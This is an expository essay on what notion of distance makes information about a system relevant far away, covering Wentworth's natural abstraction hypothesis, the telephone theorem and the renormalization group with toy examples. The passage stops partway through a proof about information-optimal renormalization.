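# What notion of distance makes information about a system relevant far from it

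## What it means for information to matter far from a system

A palm-sized steel gear contains roughly 10²⁴ atoms, each with its own position and velocity. Almost none of that detail matters outside the gear. If one atom vibrates a little harder, its neighbours vibrate differently too, but the effect is lost among the other vibrations a short distance away. The gear's rotation speed does matter outside, because it determines how fast the next gear turns, and so how fast a fan at the far end of the drive shaft moves air across the room.

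In *Anatomy of a Gear*, Wentworth (2020) uses a rotating gear to explain why people think of a gearbox as made of gears, when they could also think of it as atoms or as one sealed box. The average motion of the atoms in any small chunk of the gear gives a decent estimate of the gear's rotation speed, and therefore of the average motion in every other chunk. The rest of the motion in that chunk is informative only about nearby atoms. Describing the velocities of *n* atoms takes 3*n* numbers, but the rotation speed alone is nearly as useful for predicting what happens elsewhere in the gearbox.

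Perhaps many ordinary concepts, such as "temperature" and "gear speed", are summaries of this kind, which track the little information that still makes a difference far away. This idea needs a definition of "far", and distance in metres is a poor one. A message can cross an ocean by cable and arrive intact, but Wentworth notes in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* (2020) that the exact voltages in a processor's arithmetic unit stop mattering within a few microns. It is therefore unclear in what sense the fan is far from the atom, and whether a different sense of "far" would pick out a different summary. Changing the question certainly can change the summary, since someone who strikes the gear and asks what sound it makes needs to know about the vibrations that the rotation speed leaves out.

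### The vocabulary

Most of the definitions apply to a very small example. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth (2022) considers a coin flip and a slip of paper on which someone records the result. We can add a second slip, which someone else copies from the first without seeing the coin.

The entropy of a variable, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin has one bit. Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The first slip shares one bit with the coin if it is always right, and 0.53 bits if it is wrong one time in ten.

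Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if an observer who knows the third can learn nothing more about either one from the other. In symbols, P(X,Y|Z) = P(X|Z) P(Y|Z). Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the example of a die with an unknown bias. A run of sixes raises the probability that someone assigns to another six if they don't know the bias, but not if they do. The bias is a latent variable, which people don't observe directly but posit to explain how the observed variables are related.

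A summary f(X) is any function of a system's detailed state X that keeps some information and discards the rest. It is a sufficient statistic for a target Y if it keeps everything in X that helps predict Y, so that P(Y|f(X)) = P(Y|X). For example, the number of heads in a thousand flips of a bent coin is sufficient for estimating how bent the coin is, so the order of the flips can be discarded. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) say in *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's programme, that when X and Y are very far apart, X usually contains little information that helps predict Y, so a sufficient statistic can be small and starts to resemble a concept.

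A causal graph draws an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, here coin → first slip → second slip. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates two sides of the graph, so that once an observer knows the variables in the set, everything on one side is independent of everything on the other. The first slip is a Markov blanket between the coin and the second slip, because someone who has read the first slip learns nothing more about the second by looking at the coin. In a solid gear, a closed shell of metal is a Markov blanket between the chunk inside it and the rest of the gear.

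An intervention sets a variable from outside, so the variable no longer depends on its usual causes. Reading "heads" on the first slip gives evidence about the coin, but overwriting the slip with "heads" gives none, though it changes what the copyist will write on the second slip.

The data processing inequality ties these notions to distance. If A, B and C form a chain A → B → C, with C independent of A given B, then I(A;C) ≤ I(A;B). A second slip made only from the first, by rule or at random, therefore cannot carry more information about the coin than the first does. Likewise, information about a source cannot increase as it passes from one blanket to the next. The inequality does not determine how fast the information falls, or whether some of it is never lost.

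### Two toy systems

The first is a noisy chain, a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. A fair coin flip sets the first cell, and every later cell copies the one before it with a 10% chance of error.

We can write the two values as +1 and −1. Neighbours agree with probability 0.9 and disagree with probability 0.1, so the average of their product, which here is their correlation, is 0.8. The errors are independent, so the correlations between neighbours multiply, and cells *n* steps apart have correlation 0.8ⁿ. They differ with probability *q* = (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/2, and their mutual information is one bit minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *q*.

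| Steps apart | Correlation | Chance the cells differ | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 10% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 18% | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 34% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 45% | 0.008 |

Further out, each extra step removes a little over a third of the remaining information. The information never reaches zero, so any cutoff between "near" and "far" depends on how much information one chooses to ignore. Prediction and control also differ in this chain. Reading the fifth cell gives exactly as much information about the fourth as about the sixth, but overwriting it changes the odds for the sixth and not the fourth.

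In the second toy model, each cell in two 25-cell blocks copies the same hidden fair bit, with an independent 10% chance of error, so all 50 cells are independent given the hidden bit. Any two cells, wherever they are, have correlation 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and share 0.32 bits, the same as cells two steps apart in the chain. A single cell is wrong about the hidden bit 10% of the time, but a majority vote over one block is wrong only about once in six million tries, so the two blocks share very nearly one bit.

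This is a fair simplified model of the gear in one respect, because many small, noisy pieces each carry an estimate of the same quantity, and pooling them makes the estimate precise. But clamping a patch of a real gear stops the rest of the gear, while overwriting all 25 cells of one block changes nothing in the other, because the hidden bit causes both. The first block therefore matters about as much as possible for predicting the second, but not at all for intervening on it.

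### Where the question came from

Wentworth works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. His posts on abstraction began as a series, *Abstraction 2020*, whose stated aim was a theory of abstraction for embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. The core proposal, in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, is that a good summary of a variable keeps all the information relevant to anything outside a set of "nearby" variables. What counts as nearby depends on the application and can be defined by points in space, moments in time, or Markov blankets in a graph. An astronomer predicting the sun's path can treat other stars as points. A driver planning a route through Los Angeles can forget how they left San Francisco, except for which highway they took and roughly when they will arrive. The post distinguishes summaries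 that support prediction from those that support planning, which must remain valid under interventions.

A second post, *Public Static* (2020), shows how much depends on what counts as far. Wentworth starts there from a broader definition, on which a summary is good if it correctly answers some set of queries about the detailed system. Any map of any territory meets this definition if the queries are whichever ones the map happens to answer. Wentworth therefore uses distance to restrict the queries. Noisy variables lie between the system and its distant surroundings and wipe out the fine detail, and the legitimate queries are the ones about what lies beyond the noise. This only works if something other than the modeller's convenience settles what is distant. A modeller who could choose freely what counts as far could again limit the queries to ones the map happens to answer.

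Daniel Filan pressed Wentworth on this in an episode of the podcast AXRP (2022). Wentworth answered in terms of nested Markov blankets, where one thing is far from another if an influence has to cross many blankets to get there. He agreed that this gives no unit of length, since blankets can be packed tightly or loosely. Filan then imagined a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth accepted that blankets drawn outward in different directions may yield different abstractions, so in that version of the theory the choice of distance can change the summary. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* had tried to fix this a few months earlier, with a construction meant to give one summary that works for every choice of nested blankets.

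The larger claim behind all this is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth divided into three in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021):

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary "much lower-dimensional than the system itself" can represent the information relevant far away.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
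- Convergence: "a wide variety of cognitive architectures" will arrive at roughly the same summaries and rely on them.

He considers the first two empirical and the third partly a matter of proving theorems. If all three held, people and AI systems would share many concepts, and people could say precisely which ones they meant when giving an AI a goal.

The best case for the hypothesis is a gas in a box. Collisions amplify any uncertainty about the molecules until, as *The Plan* (2025), a yearly research update, puts it, only the energy, the number of particles and the volume still help to predict the motion. This is a property of the gas, and it holds for any observer who starts with some uncertainty. It is less clear how far this generalises. In the comments under the 2021 post, one reader proposed separating a "useful abstraction hypothesis" from a "unique" one. The success of compact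 summaries in science supports the first. The second requires that there be one right set of summaries, and the reader thought that rival scientific schools and cultures with different concepts counted against it. A second reader found the hypothesis more plausible for "trees" than for "justice", because human ideas of justice probably also depend on innate social instincts. Wentworth replied to the second reader that minds need not all have the same concepts; islanders near the equator, for example, may never form a concept of snow. He claimed that if two minds both have a concept of snow, their versions won't be arbitrarily close together and yet different. *An Ontology of Representations* (2026) objected that the environmental pressures towards shared concepts are themselves "scale-dependent and observer-relative". If so, the distance depends partly on the observer.

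### What to ask of a definition of "far"

Besides counting blankets, the main candidates are changing the length scale, counting the places that hold the same information, sorting concepts by the observations they bear on, and replacing distance with intervention. The same five questions apply to each.

- What supplies the distance? It may come from the physics, from a graph that somebody drew, or from the observer's interests. A definition that takes it from the modeller owes some reason why the modeller couldn't have chosen otherwise.
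- What does the summary keep? The toys give a quick check here. In the chain, everything about the first cell fades with distance. In the shared bit, one bit is available from both blocks, and whether it counts as relevant depends on whether the definition concerns prediction or control.
- Is the result unique? Relabelling is harmless, since Celsius and Fahrenheit readings are functions of each other and so hold the same information. A more awkward case comes from Chan, Lang and Jenner. One mind might track a gear's speed and its temperature, and another only some weighted sum of the two. The weights can vary smoothly, which gives a continuous family of slightly different summaries, and a theory of natural concepts needs grounds for rejecting nearly all of them.
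- How does it behave with error? Majority votes in the two blocks disagree about three times in ten million. Yet no quantity that varies at all can be computed from each block with certainty of agreement, because every pattern of copying errors has some chance of occurring. A definition that demands exact agreement finds nothing in common between the blocks. A usable one has to tolerate small errors and bound the damage they do.
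- Can anyone compute it? Written out in full, the joint distribution of a hundred two-state patches of metal has 2¹⁰⁰ entries, about 10³⁰. There is also a subtler problem, which Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrate with a function that is easy to compute but cryptographically hard to reverse. Its output contains every bit of information about its input, and an observer who holds only the output can do almost nothing with it. Mutual information makes no distinction between that output and a plain copy.

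## Distance as the number of barriers a signal must cross

In the game of Telephone, players stand in a line and whisper a message from one end to the other. Each player hears only the one before, so anything the last player knows about the original message came through everyone in between. In *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), Wentworth models the whole physical world this way. Each player corresponds to a Markov blanket, and the distance between two things is the number of blankets a signal must cross to get from one to the other.

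To find the barriers in a physical system, we can draw a causal graph of its small parts and a closed line around the source. The variables at the tails of the arrows that cross the line form a blanket, because every influence between the inside and the outside goes through them. A larger line around the first gives another blanket, and so on outwards. Around a hot toaster, for example, the blankets are successive layers of air, each passing some information about the toaster's temperature to the next. Blankets can also extend through time. If someone seals a box and opens it a day later, the inside can only have interacted with the outside through the walls, or through the state of the box when it was closed and opened.

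Physical influences are local, so a signal that travels far must cross many blankets even if its path looks direct. One reader of the post objected that starlight reaches the eye in a single hop, and that information from an old photograph of a star reaches us in two. Wentworth replied that the light could hit something anywhere along its path, and the photograph could fade in any year. The journey seems like one hop only because each layer preserves the information almost perfectly.

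If the blankets are complete, information that vanishes from one layer can't return in a later one. Another reader pointed out an apparent exception, in which a listener misses a word and asks for it again a week later. But the speaker has to remember the word for that week, so any complete blanket between the two conversations must include the speaker's memory. In practice, it may be hard to know whether a blanket is complete.

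### The theorem and its proof

Let M₀ be the source and M₁, M₂, … the blankets around it. They form a Markov chain, M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → …, so each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. The proof uses only this conditional independence, so the arrows need not be causal. The theorem therefore covers prediction but not the effects of interventions.

1. By the data processing inequality, I(M₀;Mₙ₊₁) ≤ I(M₀;Mₙ), so information about the source can only fall from one layer to the next.
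2. Mutual information cannot be negative.
3. A sequence that never rises and has a floor must approach a limit, provided it starts out finite. The limit may be zero.
4. Close to the limit, there is almost nothing left to lose, so nearly all the remaining information gets through each further layer.
5. Suppose that one step loses exactly nothing. An observer who knows Mₙ learns nothing more about the source from Mₙ₊₁, because the variables form a chain, and in this case an observer who knows Mₙ₊₁ learns nothing more from Mₙ either. If the values m and m′ can occur together in the two layers, then P(M₀|m) = P(M₀|m,m′) = P(M₀|m′).
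6. Let fₙ(m) = P(M₀|Mₙ=m), the probabilities that someone who sees m in layer n should assign to the possible states of the source. Then fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1.

Wentworth calls the last equation a deterministic constraint. It describes a quantity that an observer could compute from either layer with the same result, and that contains all the information the two layers contain about the source.

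For example, suppose the original message is "dish", "fish", "cat" or "hat", with equal probability, so it carries two bits. Every player passes on a word of the right length but has a 10% chance of swapping it for the other word of that length. The length carries one bit, which always survives, while the information about which of the two words it was decays exactly as in the noisy chain. The first listener has 1.53 bits about the original and the tenth has 1.008. If the tenth hears "fish", the original was "fish" with probability 55% and "dish" with probability 45%. Far down the line the odds are nearly even, and players can recover only the length.

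Wentworth sketched the argument. In *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* (2023), Leon Lang proved the case where no information about the source is lost between adjacent layers, for variables with finitely many values. Two adjacent layers share the same amount of information with the source if and only if there is a function of each layer such that the two functions agree with probability 1 and each is sufficient for predicting the source. The proof does not cover chains in which the information keeps falling towards its limit without ever reaching it.

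Chan, Lang and Jenner covered those chains in *Natural Abstractions*. Their version holds for any Markov chain whose variables are discrete or have probability densities. It states that there are functions f₁, f₂, … such that

- P(M₀|Mₙ) = P(M₀|fₙ(Mₙ)) for every n, so each fₙ is a sufficient statistic for the source;
- fₙ(Mₙ) converges in probability to some random variable F, which means that the chance of a gap between them larger than any given tolerance goes to zero.

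The functions are the same conditional probabilities as before. The proof compares layer n with a layer k steps further out. The information lost between them equals I(M₀;Mₙ|Mₙ₊ₖ), the number of bits layer n adds about the source when the outer layer is already known. Since the information approaches a limit, this loss is arbitrarily small for every k once n is large enough. The source and layer n are then nearly independent given the outer layer, so the two layers give nearly the same conditional probabilities for the source.

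"Deterministic in the limit" means that the values computed at adjacent layers get closer together, not that they are equal more often. In the noisy chain, someone who reads a 1 ten steps from the source should put the probability that the source was 1 at 55.4%, and someone who reads a 1 at the eleventh step should put it at 54.3%. The functions f₁₀ and f₁₁ never take the same value, and the same is true of every other adjacent pair, but all the values approach 50% as the distance from the source grows.

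### A chain, a gas and a tree of strings

In the noisy chain, a cell twenty steps from the source has about 0.0001 bits of information about it, and a cell fifty steps away has about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ bits. More careful copying only slows the loss. If each copyist makes one error in a million, 0.013 bits remain after a million steps. Over a long enough distance, even a small fixed error rate removes nearly all the information, and Wentworth concludes that information at a distance is roughly all or nothing.

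"All" here means everything left after the early losses. Suppose the copyists improve along the chain, with error rates of 10%, then 1%, then 0.1%, and so on. The correlation with the source falls to 0.78 and stays there, because the later copyists reproduce an already imperfect record almost perfectly. About half a bit therefore survives any number of further steps.

For the gas, Wentworth places the blankets at successive times. Each one is a snapshot of every molecule in a closed box, and the box's past gives no information about its future beyond what the snapshot in between contains. Energy, particle number and volume have the same value in every snapshot, so they are deterministic constraints. Temperature, density and pressure hold the same information and would work equally well. Energy would not be one of the constraints if the walls conducted heat, and Wentworth would add another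 conserved quantity if someone found one.

The theorem does not explain why the rest of the detail disappears. In a gas of perfectly elastic balls that obey Newton's laws, each snapshot determines the next and can be worked out from it, so no information is lost. The surviving summary would then be the position and velocity of every ball. Wentworth's argument therefore also needs a plausible physical assumption from outside the theorem, that the collisions amplify some uncertainty, which he takes to be quantum.

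In the gas and the game with four words, some quantity passes exactly from layer to layer, but in Wentworth's third case none does. Someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of an original, then throws the original away. They cut two new pieces to match each of those, throw the old ones away, and continue. Each cut adds an independent random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Layer n has 2ⁿ strings, and none of them is an exact copy.

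A single line of descent is just another noisy chain. After *n* cuts, its errors have added up to a variance of *n*σ², which grows without limit. The average length of a whole layer behaves differently. The cuts that produce layer k add 2ᵏ independent errors, and each of them affects an equal share of the later strings, so together they add only σ²/2ᵏ to the variance of the average. The total after n layers is

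σ²/2 + σ²/4 + … + σ²/2ⁿ = σ²(1 − 2⁻ⁿ),

which tends to σ². However many generations pass, the layer as a whole is as good as one measurement of the original string with an error of σ.

| Layer | Strings | Typical error of one string | Typical error of the average | Typical gap between this average and the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.0σ | 0.71σ | 0.50σ |
| 5 | 32 | 2.2σ | 0.98σ | 0.13σ |
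| 10 | 1,024 | 3.2σ | 1.00σ | 0.02σ |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 4.5σ | 1.00σ | 0.0007σ |

The last column shows the deterministic constraint forming. The averages of adjacent layers are never exactly equal, but the gap between them shrinks fast enough for information to survive. This case matters more for ordinary objects than an exact conservation law, because a gear or a chair consists mostly of many noisy parts that each reflect the same thing.

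Wentworth suspected, but had no proof, that every constraint that holds only in the limit is an average of this kind, in which many independent errors cancel. The improving copyists appear to be a counterexample, since each layer is a single cell and there is nothing to average. But the example is artificial. Real copying processes rarely become ten times more accurate at every step, whereas physical systems commonly hold many copies of the same information.

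### How much the theorem proves

In a comment under *The Telephone Theorem*, Lang gave what he called an "uncharitable summary" that reduces the theorem to two claims. The first is that the conditional distribution P(M₀|Mₙ) is all one needs to keep from Mₙ to predict M₀, which is true by definition. The second is that these distributions settle down as n grows, because a chain cannot keep losing information forever. Lang still found the result interesting and the proof nontrivial.

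This seems right about the mathematics. The function fₙ lists a probability for every possible state of the source, which for a toaster means every arrangement of its atoms. People don't think of a toaster that way. Lang took Wentworth's real claim to be that something simpler can replace the list, such as an average, a temperature or the length of a message. This is true in each of the cases above, but we found the simpler quantity because we already knew how the system worked. Lang had no idea how to find one for systems in general.

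Wentworth was more hopeful about this. Computing long-range probabilities directly requires summing over an enormous number of states, whereas finding a quantity that two adjacent layers share requires solving equations, which he expected to be much more tractable. Chan, Lang and Jenner doubted that the theorem supports this expectation, because it guarantees that some fₙ exists and converges but not that there is a feasible way to calculate it.

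Lang's other objection is to the direction of the prediction. The theorem always predicts M₀ and varies the layer that supplies the evidence, so fₙ summarizes the distant layer. A concept of a gear would instead have to summarize the gear, in a way that someone could use to predict many different things far away. Lang saw nothing in the theorem that allows discarding information about the nearby object for that purpose.

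The string example supports this objection. If the original string's length follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3σ, about 1.7 bits of information about it survive indefinitely. Yet the original length affects the odds for every later average, and even its hundredth decimal place has a minute effect. A summary of the original string that kept everything relevant to the distant layers would therefore have to be its exact length. Dropping the useless decimals requires deciding how much error to accept, and the theorem doesn't help with that decision. It also describes only the limit of infinitely many layers, which no real signal reaches.

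The most important gap is that the theorem doesn't require the surviving summary to be small. It applies just as well to a line of perfect copyists, who pass on every word of a long book. Reversible billiard balls are a physical example. More familiar examples are a photograph, which preserves millions of details for decades, and a genome, which passes on billions of letters with very few errors. One reader made the related point that everything we see, down to the smallest speck, has come to us from a distance, but our picture of the world is far simpler than what we see. A detail may need to survive crossing many blankets to belong to a concept, but that can't be sufficient.

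The size of the summary matters because the abstractability part of the natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that our universe has good low-dimensional summaries at large distances. In early 2022 Wentworth described this claim as "basically proven", though he added that he had not yet dealt with the dimension of the summary. Chan, Lang and Jenner rejected that description because the claim is about the dimension. They agreed that the claim is true, but thought that the reasons for believing it come from examples and intuition.

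Wentworth conceded the point in his reply, writing that he had been overexcited and had made too strong a claim. His experience of physics had led him to treat deterministic constraints as more or less implying low dimension, which he now considered arguably false in general. The gas example still holds because gases do have few conserved quantities. For trees, gears or anything else, someone has to show separately that little information gets through.

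### A different sequence of blankets

The theorem holds whether the blankets are packed tightly or loosely. Skipping layers makes the sequence approach its limit in fewer steps, but it doesn't change the limit or the information that survives.

Drawing the blankets in another direction is a more serious change. The toaster has a serial number stamped on its underside, where no light reaches. The layers of air around it carry information about its temperature some way across the kitchen, but none about its serial number. If the blankets are instead hourly snapshots of the whole kitchen, the serial number is still in every snapshot after a week, when the toaster has long since cooled and its original heat has spread through the room and out of the house. So the temperature is what matters far from the toaster if we measure distance in layers of air, but the serial number is what matters if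 we measure it in hours.

Wentworth presented this freedom as a strength of the theorem, since one can choose any nested sequence of blankets and look for the constraints that persist through it. He also hoped that all the natural abstractions in an environment would fit into one "global ontology", from which each agent takes the part it needs. The theorem does not show how to combine the summaries from different sequences, or give a reason to prefer some sequences to others. As Chan, Lang and Jenner put it, "Which abstraction you get depends on these Markov blankets." In his next proposal, Wentworth tried to avoid choosing blankets by repeatedly redrawing variables at random to see what information persists. Most of the other accounts of relevance are also attempts to derive summaries from something that depends less on the observer than a path outwards from the source does.

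## Distance as length scale: the renormalization group

A sequence of blankets has to start from a chosen source, but physicists who study magnets and fluids usually have no particular source in mind. They want to know how a whole material behaves at larger and larger scales, and which microscopic details still matter there. "Far" here means at a scale that is large compared with the spacing between the material's smallest parts. In 1966, Leo Kadanoff proposed a way to answer these questions. Kenneth Wilson developed it into a method of calculation, the renormalization group, and received the 1982 Nobel Prize for this work.

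The standard example is the Ising model, in which each site of a lattice holds a spin *s* that is either +1 or −1. The spins can represent tiny magnets that point up or down. In MIT's *Position Space Renormalization Group*, a set of lecture notes, they also represent two kinds of atom in a mixture, or the full and empty cells of a gas. The probability of a whole pattern of spins is

P(s) ∝ exp(K Σ sᵢsⱼ + h Σ sᵢ),

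where the first sum runs over neighbouring pairs and the second over single spins. The numbers K and h are couplings, which set how strongly the parts affect one another and how strongly they respond to an outside influence. A large K makes neighbours likely to agree, and a positive h, which represents a magnetic field, favours +1. K is an interaction energy divided by the temperature, so heating the material makes K smaller.

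One step of the procedure has three parts:

1. Replace the spins with fewer spins, either by deleting some of them or by putting a single new spin in place of each block.
2. Sum over everything the step removed, to get the probabilities of the spins that remain, and write these in the same form as before with new couplings.
3. Rescale, so that the remaining spins are again one unit apart.

The couplings change as we repeat the step, and physicists call this movement a flow. A fixed point is a set of couplings that the step leaves unchanged, so the system has the same statistics at every scale. Close to a fixed point, each step multiplies a small departure by a factor that depends on its direction. The direction is relevant if the factor is greater than 1, irrelevant if it is less than 1, and marginal if it is exactly 1.

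A coupling is "relevant" here if it grows under coarse-graining. The term doesn't mean that the coupling is useful to anyone, and it doesn't directly mean that the coupling is informative about something far away. Couplings are part of the law that governs the spins, whereas the summaries in the earlier examples described a system's current state. For a gear, the stiffness of the steel would be a coupling and the current rotation speed would not.

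If two materials differ only in irrelevant directions, each renormalization step shrinks the difference until they have the same large-scale behaviour. This is called universality, and it explains why simple models can predict some properties of real materials exactly.

### The noisy chain again

The noisy chain, in which each cell copies the one before with a 10% chance of error, is a one-dimensional Ising model with h = 0. Neighbours agree nine times as often as they disagree. In the Ising chain this ratio is e²ᴷ, so K = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The correlation between neighbours is tanh K = 0.8, as before.

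Now we delete every second cell. Write *t* for tanh K, and consider a deleted cell *s* between two remaining cells s₁ and s₂. Each bond contributes a factor proportional to 1 + *t* times the product of its two spins. Summing over both values of *s* gives

(1 + ts₁s)(1 + tss₂) → 2(1 + t²s₁s₂),

because s² = 1 and the terms with a single *s* cancel. The result has the same form as a single bond, with *t*² in place of *t*. The new coupling therefore satisfies tanh K′ = tanh² K, and no other kind of coupling appears.

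| Steps | Spacing in original cells | tanh K | K | Correlation length in current spacings | Chance neighbours differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 4.5 | 10% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.2 | 18% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 1.1 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 49% |

The correlation length is 1/|ln 0.8|, or about 4.5 of the original cells. Each step leaves this physical length unchanged but doubles the unit of measurement, so the length's numerical value halves. After four steps, the remaining cells are almost independent coin flips.

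The chain has two fixed points when h = 0. At K = 0, the cells are independent. This fixed point is stable because K′ ≈ K² for small K, so any weak coupling shrinks quickly. At infinite K, all cells have the same value. This fixed point is unstable because a very large but finite K falls by about 0.35 at each step and keeps falling until it is small. Any finite coupling therefore eventually flows to zero, as stated in MIT's notes.

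A chain with one copying error in a million has a correlation length of about 500,000 cells, and nineteen steps reduce it to less than one spacing. The chain then flows to the same fixed point as the chain with 10% errors. This agrees with the telephone theorem, which gave the same result for both chains, but the theorem followed one signal from one source, while the flow covers the whole chain at once.

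Whether a coupling is relevant depends on which fixed point the system is near. Near the fixed point at infinite K, each step doubles a small magnetic field h, because each surviving cell almost always agrees with a deleted neighbour, and the field on that neighbour adds to the field on the surviving cell. At K = 0 the deleted cells have no influence on the surviving cells, so h stays the same and is marginal.

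### Two dimensions and the critical point

On a square lattice, we can delete every second spin in a checkerboard pattern. Each deleted spin had four neighbours instead of two. SLAC's lecture notes *The Migdal Recursion Formula* show that summing over a deleted spin produces the original kind of coupling between neighbours on the new lattice, but also a coupling between spins on opposite sides of the deleted one and a fourth-order coupling among all four. The next step produces still more kinds, so an exact calculation has to track a growing list.

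The crudest approximation drops the new kinds of coupling, which leaves K′ = 2 artanh(tanh² K). This differs from the chain's equation only by the factor of 2, which appears because two deleted spins now contribute to each new bond. That factor creates a third fixed point between the other two. The approximation puts it at K = 0.609, whereas the exact value is 0.4407. A better approximation, due to Alexander Migdal, gives the exact value in the limit of very small changes of scale.

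If K starts below this value, it flows to zero, and the material is disordered at large scales. If K starts above it, K flows to infinity and the spins line up. If K starts exactly at the critical value, it stays there. Since each step then leaves the system unchanged but reduces the correlation length measured in current lattice spacings, the correlation length must be infinite.

At the critical point of the two-dimensional Ising model, the correlation length is infinite, but the correlation between spins still falls towards zero with distance, and so does the information they carry about each other. Each doubling of a large distance multiplies the correlation by about 0.84, whereas in the chain, doubling the distance squares it. At the critical point there is therefore no characteristic length beyond which the information has practically gone.

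The departure from the critical temperature and the magnetic field are the two relevant directions at this fixed point. How fast the temperature departure grows determines the exponent ν, where the correlation length is proportional to |T − T_c|^(−ν) near the critical temperature T_c. In two dimensions ν is exactly 1, so the departure doubles whenever the length scale doubles. If a magnet is 0.1% away from its critical temperature, the departure becomes large after about ten doublings, so the correlation length is roughly a thousand lattice spacings.

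The extra couplings on the growing list change the value of T_c, but they are irrelevant in the technical sense, and ν doesn't depend on them. Models with the same dimension, the same symmetries and short-range interactions therefore share their exponents. This is better evidence for abstractability than the gas in a box, because a calculation shows which two directions grow, whereas with the gas someone had to notice that few quantities survive.

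However, some large-scale quantities depend so sensitively on an irrelevant coupling that it affects them no matter how small it becomes. Physicists call such couplings "dangerously irrelevant".

### Choosing what each step keeps

Nothing so far determines which spins a step should keep. We deleted alternate spins, a rule called decimation. Kadanoff's rule replaces each block with a single spin whose value is set by majority vote. In MIT's notes, the choice between such rules depends on how simple the resulting calculation is. Decimation is ideal in one dimension, but in two dimensions it immediately generates long-range couplings and has no fixed point at the critical temperature unless we drop those couplings. Physicists had to find a good rule for each system, and the rule defines the summary. If large-scale concepts are the variables that survive coarse-graining, then the most interesting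 part of the work is choosing the rule, which happens before the flow begins.

Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, proposed a general criterion for summarizing part of a system. They divide the system into a small block V, a buffer B around it, and the environment E beyond the buffer. They then choose the summary H of the block that has the largest mutual information I(H;E) with the environment, where H consists of a fixed number of two-valued variables. This criterion is close to Wentworth's proposal that a good summary keeps the information relevant outside a set of nearby variables, but it also limits the summary's size.

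They used restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network that represents a probability distribution, to search for the best summary. The networks received samples of a system's configurations but no description of its energy or interactions. For a 2×2 block of the two-dimensional Ising model and a one-bit summary, the search gave equal weight to all four spins, as in Kadanoff's majority vote.

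The second system, the dimer model, was harder. Dominoes cover a lattice so that every site belongs to exactly one domino, and all coverings are equally likely. The natural large-scale variables resemble the components of an electric field rather than dominoes. Physicists had already found these variables with a clever mathematical mapping, and the search found them from 8×8 blocks of raw data. Koch-Janusz and Ringel also added noise to the lattice in the form of strongly linked pairs of spins, arranged in a conspicuous regular pattern, and the best summary gave them no weight.

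Koch-Janusz and Ringel tested the method quantitatively by applying up to four steps of it to a 128×128 Ising lattice at temperatures around the critical one. Systems that started below the critical temperature flowed towards order, and those above it towards disorder. The point where the flow changed direction gave the critical temperature to within 1%, and they estimated ν as 1.0 ± 0.15, compared with the exact value of 1.

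They also trained a network in the ordinary way, to reproduce the distribution of the dimer data as accurately as possible. It learned patterns quite different from those that matter at large scales. This counts against an earlier claim that such training performs renormalization automatically, since a compact model of the data need not summarize what matters far away.

### The buffer

The criterion depends on leaving out the buffer. Suppose one noise spin is in the block and its partner is just outside. The two nearly always agree, so copying the first gives almost a full bit of information about the second. Without a buffer, a one-bit summary that copied this spin would probably beat one that tracked the field, because the field makes only a modest difference to any distant region. A buffer wide enough to contain the partner removes this advantage. But if the partner were ten sites away,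 an eight-site buffer would not contain it, and the noise would again look important.

The width of the buffer therefore defines "far", and somebody has to choose it. Koch-Janusz and Ringel recommend making it about as wide as the block. To save computing time, they also limited the environment so that the block, buffer and environment together were three times as wide as the block. For a 2×2 block of spins, this leaves two sites on each side, so "far" meant at most two sites away in a single step. The method reaches large scales only by repeating this step, which doubles the spacing between spins each time.

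Other versions of renormalization also take the distance as an input. According to *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group* (2021), most of them require someone to order a system's components from fine to coarse in advance. The paper examines an alternative, the information bottleneck, which compresses a signal while keeping as much information as possible about a "relevance variable" that someone has to choose.

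If the chosen variable is the distant part of the system, the two senses of "relevant" pick out the same features. *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory* (2020) proves this for systems described by a field theory. As the compression gets tighter, only the features whose correlations fall most slowly with distance remain, and these are also the features whose couplings grow fastest under coarse-graining. The summary therefore depends little on whether a physicist uses the renormalization flow or the information criterion.

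In a magnet, space and the short range of the interactions determine the ordering, and the modeller chooses only the buffer's width, so the choice of buffer is not arbitrary in the way Wentworth feared in *Public Static*. The width matters little if the noise and the large-scale features have very different sizes, but it is undefined without a space. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) calls the method well suited to "homogeneous spatial systems", which excludes most neural networks because they have no built-in space.

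### When full information keeps the law simple

A good rule should also leave the new law no more complicated than the old one. If each step lengthened the range of interactions, the calculation would soon become unmanageable. Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory*, proved that a step which captures all the information about the environment doesn't lengthen that range.

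Take a one-dimensional system and make the blocks large enough that each interacts only with the blocks next to it. Let V be one block, and let its two neighbouring blocks be the buffer. Suppose the summary H satisfies I(H;E) = I(V;E).

1. H is a sufficient statistic for the environment, so P(E|H) = P(E|V).
2. V is a barrier between the left and right parts of the environment, so they are independent once V is known.
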